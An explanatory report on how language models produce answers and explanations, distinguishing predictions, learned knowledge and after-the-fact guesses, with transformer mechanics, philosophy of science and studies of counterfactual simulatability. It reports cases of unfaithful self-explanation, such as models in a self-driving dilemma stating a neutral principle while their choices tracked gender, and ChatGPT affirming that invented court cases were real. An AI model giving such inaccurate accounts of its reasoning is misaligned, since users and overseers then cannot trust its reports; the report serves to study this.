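# Telling prediction, learned knowledge and after-the-fact guesswork apart in a model's explanations

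## How a language model produces an answer and then an explanation

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly estimating which piece of text comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. People often ask them why a currency fell, why a loan application looks risky, or why the last reply was 8 and not 6. The model nearly always gives reasons. It may be predicting something nobody has observed yet, repeating an explanation from the text it learned from, or giving the most plausible-sounding story for an outcome that is already known. All three can look the same on the screen, and telling them apart starts with understanding how the model produces text.

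### Tokens, layers and the next-token step

A language model works on tokens rather than letters or whole words. A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into these tokens, which are pieces from a fixed list called the vocabulary. Common words tend to get one token each, and rarer words may need several. *Geometric Realizations of Capability Spaces of Large Models and Zigzag Persistent Homology* (2026) gives the example of "persistent homology", which may become two or more tokens, depending on the tokenizer.

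In next-token prediction, the model takes in a sequence of tokens and estimates how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. A separate step, called sampling, picks one token at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. The model then runs again on the longer text, so a 200-token reply takes 200 rounds. The model produces answers, apologies and explanations in this same way.

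Because of the random draw, the same question can get different answers. Users could once reduce this randomness with sampling controls. *Thinking*, a page in Anthropic's developer documentation for its Claude models, states that since an October 2026 version of the interface, any request that uses these controls returns an error. Outside observers of Claude can therefore no longer keep the draw from varying.

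Between the tokens going in and the probabilities coming out lie the layers. Each token occupies a position, and at each position the model keeps a long list of numbers that every layer reads and adds to. These numbers are the activations. A small model that the researchers behind *TokEval* (2026) trained to compare tokenizers has 24 layers, 1,536 numbers per position and a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. At the bottom, the list encodes little more than which token stands at that position. At the top, one multiplication turns it into a score for every possible next token. In the notation of Tirosh, Amos and Geva (2026), in *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision*, the probabilities at position $i$ are

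$$p_i = \mathrm{softmax}(U h_i^L)$$

where $h_i^L$ is the list at that position after the last layer $L$, $U$ is a fixed table with one row per vocabulary item, and softmax rescales the scores into positive numbers that add up to one.

The middle layers matter most for explanations. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of Claude models, describes a test with the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the output, but the researchers found an activation pattern for it in the middle layers. When they replaced that pattern with the one for "ant", the model's top answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step questions of this kind, such swaps made the matching new answer the top one in 70% of trials with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 54% with the smaller Haiku 4.5. So there is, at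 least sometimes, a fact about why a model gave an answer. An explanation is faithful if it states what determined the answer, and a faithful one here would have to mention spiders.

### What training puts in

The parameters, which are the numbers that define the layers, are set during training. In pretraining, developers run the model over an enormous amount of text and adjust the parameters to give a higher probability to the token that came next. That is, they minimise the average of $-\log p(x_{i+1} \mid x_1, \ldots, x_i)$. The model learns grammar and facts this way, and becomes thoroughly familiar with how people give reasons. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, another study of Claude models, points out that the training data include people describing their own thoughts. A model can therefore give a convincing account of its inner workings without inspecting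 them.

Further training on material such as conversations turns the pretrained model, which continues text, into an assistant. It also encourages the model to explain its answers. In *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?*, Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues (2023) observed that models tuned on human conversations to be "helpful" often give reasons nobody asked for. For example, a model that labels a film review positive may go on to list "fantastic" and "memorable" as the words that decided it. Huang and colleagues call these self-explanations, a term that covers any account a model gives, in words, of why it gave an answer.

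Later training changes a model's internal activations as well as its replies. The Claude researchers compared a finished model with its pretrained version and found that, after later training, reactions such as safety concerns appeared in the activations while the model was still processing the user's message. But neither pretraining nor later training, as developers ordinarily run them, compares an explanation with the computation that produced the answer. Pretraining rewards text that resembles human text, and later training mostly rewards text that people or other models judge to be good.

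### One exchange, followed through

Suppose a user asks how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The tokenizer splits the question into tokens, and the model processes them all together, layer by layer. At the last position, the top layer gives each possible next token a probability, perhaps 0.95 for "8", with the rest spread over the other tokens. The sampler draws "8". The model then runs once more to produce a marker that ends the turn, which completes the computation of the answer.

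The user now types, "Why did you say that?" This goes at the end of the text, after the original question and the answer. The model then does exactly what it did before, predicting one token at a time. "Because" is a likely next token, then "spiders", then "have", and the model produces each word in a new run that takes in all the preceding text, including the "8". The explanation is therefore a new computation, not a readout of the one that produced the answer, although the two may well agree.

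When "8" has a probability of 0.95, the sampler can still occasionally pick "6". If the user then asks why, the model might correct itself, or it might give a reason for 6, perhaps that the user must have had an insect in mind. The true cause would be the random draw, and the model never receives the random number behind it. The model could write a reason for 6 just as easily if a developer had typed the "6" into its turn by hand, because the text would be the same.

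### Can the model reach its earlier states?

A language model writes its answer and its explanation by the same next-token process, and no separate channel reports on how it produced the answer. This partly supports two papers that question self-explanations. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) gives as its first reason for doubt that models lack access to the internal processes that generate their outputs. It cites *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (2024), in which the computer scientist Advait Sarkar argued that these texts are not really explanations and proposed calling them "exoplanations", to mark that they come from outside the process they describe. Many people also conclude that a model has nothing to go on but its own words, but this is wrong for transformers, the design behind most current language models.

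The reason is attention, the operation that moves information between positions in a transformer. At each layer, the model computes a query, a key and a value from the activations at each position. It then compares the query with the keys of earlier positions, and the better a key matches, the more of that position's value it adds to the current one. Because keys and values come from activations, they can carry much more than the identity of the word. Engineers call the store of keys and values the key-value cache, but *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the term "key-value memory" instead, since later tokens use it as a memory. When the model is about to write "Because", it can draw on keys and values from the position where it was working out "8", possibly including whatever represented "spider".

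One might object that the model goes over the whole conversation afresh each time, so that the later words change its processing of the earlier ones. In this kind of model they cannot, because a position attends only to itself and to what came before. *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) puts this as a formal property. Take a text $s$, add further tokens $w$, and for every layer $\ell$ and every position $i$ in $s$

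$$H_i^{(\ell)}(s \circ w) = H_i^{(\ell)}(s)$$

where $H_i^{(\ell)}$ is the list of activations at that position and $s \circ w$ is the longer text. A provider can therefore keep the cache or throw it away and rebuild it from the text. Rounding aside, the numbers are the same, and as nostalgebraist's *information flow in transformers*, an explainer for non-specialists, stresses, the model has no way to tell which happened.

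The access has a peculiar shape, though. Fan, Lavril and colleagues (2020), in *Addressing Some Limitations of Transformers with Feedback Memory*, pointed out that each layer can use only what earlier positions had computed in lower layers. Tirosh and colleagues set out the two routes from one position to another:

- Attention: $h_i^{\ell} \to h_j^{\ell+1}$, for any later position $j$
- The sampled token: $h_i^L \to p_i \to x_{i+1} \to h_{i+1}^0$

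Attention carries information only from lower layers to higher ones. Information can return to the first layer only through the sampled token $x_{i+1}$, which holds at most about 17 bits when the vocabulary has 100,000 entries. In a 24-layer model, every later position can use a result from layer 8 in sixteen further layers, but a result from layer 22 in only two. No later position can attend to the final list, which directly produced the "8".

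How much this restriction matters depends on how late in the layers the model works out its reasons. When the Claude researchers gave Claude Opus 4.5 the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the intermediate result 21 became prominent about 71% of the way up through the layers. The next result, 42, followed about eight percentage points higher, and the answer, 49, appeared only at the very top. A later token could use the 21 with more than a quarter of the layers left, but the 49 comes almost too late to use. The restriction also lowered accuracy in an experiment by Fan and colleagues, who trained models to track a walker's position on a small grid through 100 moves, where every move pushes the updated position up a layer. An ordinary transformer got 68% right, while a version whose lower layers could use earlier high-level results got 100%.

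A long explanation can partly get around the problem. Once the model has written "spider", that word becomes input to the first layer, and every layer can use it. Other designs restrict the model further. In the *TokEval* model, three out of four layers attend only to a window of about a quarter of the 2,048-token context. If the answer is further back, only six of the 24 layers can attend to it directly.

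None of this shows that an explanation uses the route. Anyone who knows about spiders can justify "8" from the question and answer alone, as can a second model that had no part in computing it. When the visible text is enough to predict the next word, training does little to make the model use anything else. Some evidence suggests that models can sometimes use the route. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) reports that an open model could detect a concept present only in its cached earlier states. It is a much stronger claim that a model's everyday explanations depend on such states, and we can't settle it from the architecture.

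### Reasoning before the answer, reasons after it

The explanation in the spider exchange is post hoc: the model wrote it after the answer. A chain of thought is reasoning text that a model writes before its answer, and the difference in order is a difference in what can cause what. Write $q$ for the question, $c$ for the chain of thought, $a$ for the answer, $r$ for the request for a reason and $e$ for the explanation. In the scheme of *Position* (2026), a paper on training models for self-consistency, a chain of thought gives

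$$c \sim p(\cdot \mid q), \qquad a \sim p(\cdot \mid q, c)$$

where $\sim$ means "drawn from". A post-hoc explanation reverses the order:

$$a \sim p(\cdot \mid q), \qquad e \sim p(\cdot \mid q, a, r)$$

In the first case, the model generates the answer from input that includes the reasoning, so an experimenter can cut a line of the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. In the second case, the answer already exists, so editing $e$ cannot change it. The same distinction applies within a single reply. "8, because spiders have eight legs" is post hoc, while "spiders have eight legs, so 8" is a short chain of thought.

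Reasoning that a model writes before its answer can affect the answer, but may not. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) discusses cases in which the model's activations already determine the answer before the chain of thought begins.

The leading models now write a chain of thought before most answers, but users cannot read it. Anthropic returns at most a summary written by a different model, and some recent Claude models may refuse a request to set out their internal reasoning in the reply. OpenAI does not return the raw reasoning either. A user who asks one of these models "why?" therefore gets a post-hoc explanation. What that explanation can draw on depends on a setting that controls whether the model keeps its reasoning from earlier turns. By default, OpenAI's models from before GPT-5.6 drop that reasoning, while the GPT-5.6 models keep what is available. Anthropic's Haiku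 models up to version 4.5 drop it, and its Opus models from version 4.5 onward keep it.

If the chain of thought stays in the text, the model can consult it much as a person consults notes. Removing it also changes the model's internal states, because the activations at each position depend on the text before it. The model recomputes its states at the answer's position without the reasoning, so when it explains the answer, it attends to states that did not produce that answer. A similar problem arises when a user switches models partway through a conversation, since the new model computes its own states with different parameters.

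### Three things called a prediction

Machine-learning papers use "prediction" to mean both next-token prediction and a model's output on a task, even when the task is to label a film review written years ago. Herrewijnen and colleagues use the second sense throughout, and so does Sarkar in writing of the process "underlying the prediction", where the prediction is the output that a user wants explained. Most people would first think of a third sense, a statement about something that has not happened yet.

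All three senses of "prediction" can apply to the same words. If a model writes that a certain party will win next month's election, each token comes from next-token prediction, the sentence is a prediction in the machine-learning sense, and it concerns the future. A statement about an election held before the model's training ended may read the same, but the result could have been in the training text. This report always writes "next-token prediction" in full, uses "answer" for the output to be explained, and uses "forecast" for a statement about an event whose outcome was not available to the model. "Prediction" by itself has its everyday sense of a claim that later observation can confirm or refute, whether it concerns an election or the model's own next answer.

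## What separates a prediction, learned knowledge and a guess made afterwards

A model's explanation may contain a claim that later observation can refute. It may also contain material from training, or a reason that appears only because it fits an outcome already stated in the text. An observer needs stricter definitions than everyday ones to test for any of these.

### Three definitions

An explanation is a *prediction* about a case if the model produced it before the outcome was available to it and at least one possible outcome would show it to be false. "The government will lose Sunday's vote because its partners have left the coalition", written on Friday, meets both conditions. "The vote will reflect the mood of the country", written the same day, meets only the timing condition, because any result would fit it. The case can also be the model's own behaviour. For example, the explanation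 "I label film reviews by their adjectives" implies that the model will give a review a different label if someone replaces its adjectives.

*Learned knowledge* is content that was in the model's parameters before the question arrived. Everything a model writes depends on its parameters, so the definition applies to the particular claim, not the ability to phrase it. A model uses learned knowledge when it gives the boiling point of water, but not when it takes the notice period from a contract the user has just pasted in. Learned knowledge can be a stored fact or a general rule, and *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) separates the two by how much a system has to store. A table of products needs 100 entries for single digits and 10,000 for a 100 × 100 table, while the procedure for multiplication stays the same length however long the numbers get. Choi calls the table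 memorizing and the procedure knowing, but both count as learned knowledge here. Falsehoods also count, since a model picks up popular errors from its training text in the same way as facts.

An *after-the-fact guess* is an explanation that the model produces because it is probable given the question and the known outcome, and that it would have produced just the same had the outcome come about in another way. Write $q$ for the question, $a$ for the outcome (which may be the model's own answer), $z$ for the process that in fact led to $a$, and $e$ for the explanation. Then $e$ is an after-the-fact guess if

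$$p(e \mid q, a, z) = p(e \mid q, a, z')$$

for every other process $z'$ that could have led to the same $a$. In the spider exchange, $z$ might be a computation that passed through "spider", a stray draw by the sampler, or a developer typing the "8" by hand. If the model is equally likely to write "because spiders have eight legs" in all of these cases, the real cause has no influence on the explanation. Few real explanations will satisfy the equation exactly, so guessing is a matter of degree. A guess in this sense can be true, and it involves no intent to deceive.

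### How one explanation can be two of these

Whether an explanation is a prediction depends on what it commits the model to, whether it is learned knowledge depends on where its content came from, and whether it is an after-the-fact guess depends on what would change it now. Because these are separate questions, one explanation can be more than one of the three.

Suppose someone tells a model that a bakery in a small town has closed and asks why. The model replies that flour and energy had become expensive and that customers had switched to the supermarket. It learned from its training text that bakeries often fail for these reasons, so the content is learned knowledge. But it has no other information about this bakery and would have replied the same way if the owner had retired, so the reply is also an after-the-fact guess. If the model adds that the butcher next door will close within a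 year, that sentence is a prediction.

When a model says the *Titanic* sank because it struck an iceberg, it is using learned knowledge, not guessing. If a boiler explosion had sunk the ship, books would have reported that, and the model would have learned it instead. The real cause therefore affects the explanation through the training text.

These categories can overlap, except that an explanation cannot be both a prediction and an after-the-fact guess about the same case, since the outcome either was available to the model or was not. It can be a guess about one case and a prediction about the next. The explanation "Because spiders have eight legs" comes after the model has answered 8, but it also implies that the model would answer 6 to the same question about an ant, which anyone can check by asking.

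### Three hard cases

A model's explanation of an error can be true of the model in general and still be a guess about that error. Language models have often miscounted the r's in "strawberry". *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to tokenization, since the model may receive the word as "str", "aw" and "berry", without direct access to its letters. A current model that miscounts may well give this explanation, having learned it from articles about language models. But if it would give the same explanation after a miscount caused by something else, such as randomness in sampling, it is only guessing about this particular miscount.

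Developers can also try to train models to describe themselves accurately. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) examines whether training can make a model's explanations faithful to its internal computations, and whether a model can explain its own computations better than methods derived from other models can. Where such training succeeds, the model has learned how to report, but the content of each report comes from its activations, so it is neither learned knowledge nor a guess.

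A second difficulty is that a guess can be right by luck. Suppose a model reaches "8" through the spider pattern and explains that spiders have eight legs, but would have given that explanation whatever had happened inside it. The explanation is faithful but still an after-the-fact guess, and nobody could tell that from a single exchange. More cases help rule out luck, since someone who tosses a coin to predict ten yes-or-no answers gets all ten right only about once in a thousand attempts. But a long run of correct explanations doesn't rule out informed guessing, because a well-read outsider might produce the same run from the questions and answers alone.

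Finally, a reason can become true because the model stated it. Suppose a model ranks one job applicant above another, explains that experience counted most, and then ranks twenty more pairs in the same conversation, each time by experience. The model had its explanation in front of it for all twenty rankings, so the explanation may have worked as an instruction, even though it looks like a successful prediction. An observer can test this by giving the model the same pairs in new conversations without the explanation. If experience still decides the rankings, the stated reason described a tendency the model already had.

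### Four tests

An observer can test a model's explanation by withholding the outcome, changing the input, asking another model or altering the internal state. The table, compiled for this report, summarizes what each test can reveal.

| Test | What the observer does | What it can reveal | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold the outcome | Collects the explanation before the model has the outcome | Whether the explanation commits the model to anything, and whether the commitment holds | Where the content came from |
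| Change the input | Alters the factor that the explanation names and asks again | Whether the answer depends on that factor | Whether the model consulted its own states to name it |
| Ask another model | Gives a second model the same question and answer | Whether the visible text and general knowledge are enough to produce the explanation | Whether the first model used anything more |
| Alter the internal state | Changes the activations behind the answer and keeps the text the same | Whether the explanation depends on those activations | Whether the explanation is accurate in ordinary use |

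Withholding the outcome is hard because it may have been in the model's training data. When a model explains its own behavior, the outcome is how it answers the next questions. The observer should ask those questions in a separate conversation, for the reason the job applicant example shows.

*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) tested whether models could edit an input so that their own answer would change. Larger models succeeded more often, and their edits were more likely to target the evidence that people would point to. When the prompt included rationales to guide the edits, the edits became smaller and closer to human judgement but changed the answer less reliably, so an observer judging by appearance would have preferred the less faithful explanations.

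A failed test of this kind does not always refute the explanation. An applicant might have a low income and a history of missed payments, either of which is enough for refusal. Raising the income would not change the decision, even though the low income counted against the applicant. Changing the inputs can also distinguish a memorized answer from a general rule. *Deflating Deflationism* describes a student who does well on one tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on everyone else's, perhaps because the tutor kept reusing questions. The paper also warns against reading too much into a single failure, since a model can have a capacity and fail to show it for an unrelated reason, as when it miscounts the letters in "strawberry".

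Agreement from another model is weak evidence on its own. Two models trained on similar text will give similar reasons for the bakery's closure. They would agree even if one had real access to its own states and the other had inferred the reason from outside. The result is informative if a model keeps explaining its own answers better than equally capable observers do.

Of the four tests, only altering the internal state directly tests the equation for an after-the-fact guess, because it changes $z$ while the question and the answer stay the same. An experimenter could replace the "spider" pattern with "ant", keep the original "8" in the text, and see whether the explanation still mentions spiders. This requires access to the activations, which users of a commercial chatbot do not have, so they have to rely on the other three tests.

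### Why a successful prediction may count for more

Withholding the outcome is useful only if an observer learns more from a correct prediction than from an equally good fit to a known outcome. Philosophers of science have disputed this since the nineteenth century under the name of prediction versus accommodation. Lipton (1998), in *Cambridge Contributions*, describes prediction as deriving a result that nobody has yet observed from an existing theory, and accommodation as building a theory around data the scientist already has.

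More recent work puts less weight on timing. Dellsén's *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction* (2025) counts data as predicted if the hypothesis fits them without having been designed to. Astronomers knew about the anomaly in Mercury's orbit long before Einstein, but it seems to have played no part in the construction of general relativity, so by this standard the theory predicted it. The standard is hard to apply to a language model because an observer can rarely check what information shaped an explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) notes a similar problem with people, since a theorist who knows a result may unconsciously tailor the theory to it. This difficulty is a good reason to define a model's predictions by what information was available to it, even though that definition is stricter than Dellsén's.

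Lipton rejects a popular argument for giving prediction more weight than fitting a theory to known data. The argument compares an archer who hits a target with one who shoots at a barn and then paints a bull's-eye around the arrow. Lipton uses this comparison himself, but he thinks the argument confuses the theory with the theorist. Only a theorist who predicts risks embarrassment, but the theory would have failed against different data whether it came before or after them.

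A better argument looks at what success reveals about the method. In a thought experiment by the philosopher Patrick Maher, one person watches 99 coin tosses, recites the results and adds that toss 100 will be heads. Another person writes down all 100 results in advance, also ending in heads, and gets the first 99 right. Both now hold the same theory and have the same data behind it, yet most people would trust only the person who wrote the list in advance about toss 100. If $R$ is the claim that this person has a reliable method, then

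$$P(R) \gg \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{99}\bigl(1 - P(R)\bigr)$$

unless one started out almost certain that no such method exists. A reliable method is a far likelier source of 99 correct calls than luck is. The person who merely recited the tosses has given no evidence of a method. Marc Lange, another philosopher, pointed out that the contrast nearly vanishes if the coin strictly alternates between tails and heads, because then anyone can see the pattern. Advance success matters most when the observer cannot see what ties the theory together.

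Lipton's own defence of prediction is that scientists who already know a result may fudge their theory to fit it. They may add complications, perhaps without noticing, until the theory accommodates the awkward data. If they don't know the result yet, they have no idea which complications to add. Lipton compares prediction to a double-blind drug trial, in which doctors judge more reliably because they don't know which patients received the drug.

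Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, make the worry precise. Data contain errors, so a theory that fits them too closely has fitted the errors too, and it will do badly on new data. This is overfitting. One standard guard against it, due to the statistician Hirotugu Akaike, scores a model $M$ by

$$\log \Pr(\text{Data} \mid L(M)) - k$$

where $L(M)$ is the best-fitting version of the model and $k$ is the number of parameters that one can adjust to make it fit. Every extra adjustable parameter costs a point. Hitchcock and Sober imagine two scientists, Penny Predictor and Annie Accommodator. Penny builds a theory on part of the data and correctly predicts the rest, while Annie builds hers on all of it. If an observer can compute both scores, it makes no difference who predicted what. If the observer knows neither the theories nor how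 the two built them, Penny's success is evidence that she did not overfit.

Someone reading a chatbot's explanation is usually in the position of that uninformed observer. The explanation is in ordinary language, with no count of its adjustable parts, and a model explaining why a share price fell can choose from thousands of events that day. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar problem in statistics, where a study compared so many infant experiences with so many later traits that some strong correlations were likely to appear by chance. A reason chosen from many possible ones because it fits the outcome deserves the same suspicion.

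There are also good arguments against giving predictions special weight. John Maynard Keynes called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". He thought that people who propose a hypothesis in advance usually have some independent ground for it, and that this ground is what supports the hypothesis. Colin Howson offered a counterexample to the idea that a theory gets no support from data it was built to fit. Someone draws many tickets from an urn, replacing each one, and uses the share of black tickets among the draws to estimate the share in the urn. The estimate comes entirely from the data, and the data support it very well. An explanation can also be good even if it comes after the answer. If a model gives a date and then points to the sentence in the user's contract that states it, the reason is a good one because the model had hardly any room to bend the evidence to fit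 its answer.

Dellsén argues that accommodation also has an advantage. If the data came before the hypothesis, nobody can have manipulated them to make that hypothesis look good, whereas a scientist who has published a prediction has a motive to do so. Dellsén has scientific fraud in mind, but a similar problem arises with the model that ranked applicants by experience only after naming experience as its reason, because a model that predicts its own answers also produces them and can make them fit the prediction.

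Dellsén considers this compatible with weak predictivism, the widely held view that successful prediction is a sign that a hypothesis has some other merit, such as a reliable method behind it. This is also the most defensible position on language models' explanations. A successful prediction is indirect evidence about the process that produced it, and it matters less as more direct evidence about that process becomes available.

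### If everything is next-token prediction

One could object that these distinctions are empty because a model produces every word by predicting the next token. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) comes close to this view. It describes models as stochastic engines that do not perform abduction (inferring an explanation from facts), and notes that GPT-5.1's reasoning feature uses the same token completion as everything else the model does.

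These distinctions still hold even though models produce all their explanations by completing tokens. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (Grzankowski, Downes and Forber, 2024) compares a system trained to answer questions about baseball with one trained to give baking advice. Both work by next-token prediction, so that cannot explain why the baseball system can answer questions about pitchers of the 1970s but not about how to whisk an egg. Similarly, two models may both pick the word "because" from a list of probabilities, but changing the state behind the answer may shift those probabilities in only one of them. The equation for an after-the-fact guess also describes such probabilities. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, says the token-completion objection confuses levels and argues that people, at the corresponding level,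 are predictors of their next sensation.

Researchers who agree about next-token prediction still disagree about where a model's content comes from. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati suggests that reasoning models perform "approximate retrieval" from their training data, somewhere between pattern matching and reasoning. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI maintains that they reason as a human would. When OpenAI solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question in geometry, in May 2026, its model could not have retrieved a finished proof because nobody had written one, but it could have combined familiar steps in a new way. The dispute is about learned knowledge, and knowing that the model writes one token at a time doesn't resolve it.

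### Does "why?" ask for a mechanism?

Sarkar, who coined "exoplanations", accepts that some explanations of a model are genuine but denies that a language model can supply them for its own output. Sarkar's standard is a "mechanismal explanation", which reports facts about a model's structure, training data or parameters. Examples include LIME and SHAP, two established methods that estimate how much each part of an input contributed to an answer.

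According to Sarkar, a true mechanismal explanation would draw on the parameters, activations or training data involved in the output. Sarkar's argument depends on the model being unable to access that information while it writes the explanation, in which case the explanation cannot reflect it. Asking for the answer and the explanation in a single prompt may improve the answer, Sarkar argues, but the explanation still has no grounding in the mechanism.

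The argument is sound to the extent that its premise is true, and because of attention, the premise is only partly true for transformers. The remaining objection is that the model may not use the information available to it when it produces an explanation, which would make the explanation an after-the-fact guess.

Choi questions the standard itself, arguing that a person who asks "why did you say that?" usually wants reasons that would make sense of the answer if they were true, and rarely wants a record of activations. People don't describe their neurons when they explain their own remarks either. Sarkar concedes much of this. Someone who gets a spreadsheet formula from a model needs to understand the formula much more than the model, and Sarkar thinks exoplanations can help users think critically about an output as long as nobody mistakes them for reports on the mechanism. Herrewijnen and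 colleagues argue that a self-explanation can be a good basis for action even when its faithfulness is doubtful.

Choi's reply works when the user wants to know whether the answer is right, because a justification can be checked against outside evidence without any access to the model. Sarkar recalls the New York lawyers who filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. They had asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and it replied that the case was real and could be found in legal databases. A search of those databases would have exposed the error.

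The reply fails when the user wants to know what made a difference to the answer. Suppose a model recommends refusing a loan and explains that the applicant's income is low for the sum requested. That may be true and a reasonable justification, even if the model would have approved the same application with a different address. An applicant who suspects that the address mattered is asking about a cause. Anyone who can change the address and rerun the application can answer that question without examining the model's neurons or activations.

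## Does the explanation predict what the model will do?

If a model's explanation for refusing a loan is that the applicant earned too little, a reader will expect the model to approve a similar applicant who earns more. Researchers have several related ways to test such expectations. An observer, either a person or another model, reads the answer and the explanation, then predicts how the model will answer a changed version of the question, called a counterfactual. The model answers the changed question, and the researchers count how often the observer was right. They say an explanation that makes such predictions possible has counterfactual simulatability.

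In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) first applied the test to free-form explanations by language models. Suppose a model answers that eagles can fly because all birds can fly. A reader would expect it to say that penguins can fly too. If it instead answers "no" for penguins, the explanation has misled the reader about the model, although both answers are correct. GPT-4 similarly answered that a BLT is hard to get in Casablanca because Morocco is mostly Muslim and the sandwich contains pork, but it said pork belly would not be hard to find there.

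On yes-or-no questions, when an observer could infer an answer to the changed question from the explanation, that answer matched the model's about 80% of the time. GPT-4's match rate showed no clear difference between giving reasons before the answer (81%) and after it (84%). As a check on the method, Chen and colleagues made a model justify the answer it had rejected, and the match rate fell from 83% to 38%. They also had people rate how convincing the explanations were, and these ratings had almost no correlation with the match rate. A model trained to please human raters therefore won't necessarily give explanations that help them predict its answers.

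### Subtracting what the observer could guess anyway

A success rate of 80% is hard to interpret without knowing how the observer would have done with no explanation. Most people could guess what a chatbot thinks about penguins. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore had each observer predict twice. The first time, it saw the original question, the model's answer and the changed question. The second time, it saw the explanation as well. If $A_{\text{without}}$ and $A_{\text{with}}$ are the shares of correct predictions, the Normalized Simulatability Gain is

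$$\mathrm{NSG} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}$$

If observers get 70% right without the explanations and 79% with them, they have gained 9 points out of a possible 30, so the NSG is 0.30 and the explanations have removed 30% of their errors. A score of 1 means no errors are left, and a negative score means the observers did better without the explanations. Dividing by the possible gain makes easy and hard tasks comparable, but it makes the score unstable on easy ones, where a rise from 98% to 99% gives a score of 0.50.

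A low NSG does not show that an explanation is false, because accurately explaining behaviour that observers can already predict does not raise the score. *Self-CTRL* (2026) studied training that brings a model's behaviour and its stated rules into agreement. When the training adjusted the behaviour, the accuracy of observers who had never seen the rules rose from 73.0% to 78.5%. This left less room for the rules to improve predictions, which lowered the NSG. The paper acknowledges that part of the effect may be a real failure to follow the rules on new inputs.

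### Eighteen models and 7,000 pairs of questions

The result depends heavily on which changed questions, or counterfactuals, the researchers choose. Earlier methods inserted random words or altered one feature at a time, which could produce impossible cases, such as a cancer patient in her thirties who had reached menopause after 40. Mayne and colleagues mostly used real cases. Six of their seven datasets are tables in which each row describes a person, such as a heart patient or an employee who may be about to quit. They grouped numbers such as age into bands, turned the rows into short descriptions and asked the models a yes-or-no question about each. The counterfactuals for a row were other rows that differed from it in at most two features, and they were chosen to include both true outcomes. The seventh dataset, Moral Machines, consists of generated dilemmas about self-driving cars. The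 researchers used 1,000 pairs from each dataset, for a total of 7,000.

The 18 models included leading models of late 2025 (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro) and open models with as few as 0.6 billion parameters. Five other models or members of the same families served as observers. Each model answered every input separately, so its explanation of one case could not act as an instruction for the next, as it could with the job applicants. The order of answer and explanation varied at random, so the results do not isolate post-hoc explanations.

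Explanations helped observers predict the behavior of all 18 models. The NSG ranged from 11.0% for the smallest, Qwen 3 0.6B, to 36.5% for Gemma 3 4B. For GPT-5.2, the observers' accuracy rose from 72.5% to 82.1%, an NSG of 34.7%. The NSG rose steadily with size among the Qwen models but showed no clear trend among those from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's Gemini family. Extra reasoning effort made little difference.

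Even with the best explanations, about two thirds of the observers' errors remained. Some of these errors were unavoidable because models sample their answers randomly. Mayne and colleagues estimated how many by running two models many times. An observer who always knew the most likely answer would have scored 77.8% for Qwen3-32B, compared with 35.6% for its explanations, and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B, compared with 34.9%. Randomness therefore doesn't account for most of the shortfall.

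The averages also hide large differences between subjects. The NSG was 42.8% for diabetes diagnosis but only 6.0% for the self-driving car dilemmas. On those dilemmas Gemma 3 12B scored −30.4%, which means its explanations made the observers' predictions worse. In a smaller trial on questions about social stereotypes, the two models tested scored 9.4% and 2.9%. The overall figure therefore gives little assurance that a model's stated moral reasons are its real ones.

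Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five observers predict wrongly after reading it. This happened in about 6% to 9% of cases for the larger models in their breakdown and in 15.1% for Qwen 3 0.6B. In one example, a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, which again killed the men. Its explanation had not mentioned gender. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved in much the same way.

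The trolley case suggests that models may conceal a bias, but the income data show no general pattern of this. In those data, highly misleading explanations were 60% more common when a person's education had changed, but no more common when the person's race, sex or age had changed. The definition also counts cases in which the observers would have been wrong without the explanation, so some "misleading" explanations may only have failed to help.

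### Swapping in another model's explanation

Part of the gain may come from correcting a bias in the observers. Without an explanation, they too often expected the model to change its answer. When the model had kept its answer, the observer gpt-oss-20b wrongly predicted a change 35% of the time without an explanation and 18% with one. The two strongest observers had less of this bias and gained only about 5 percentage points from explanations, compared with 11 or 12 for the others. Perhaps any sensible paragraph would have reduced the weaker observers' bias.

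To find out, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The table shows the NSG for the top three models in each family.

| Model family | Own explanation | Another model's explanation | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
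| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

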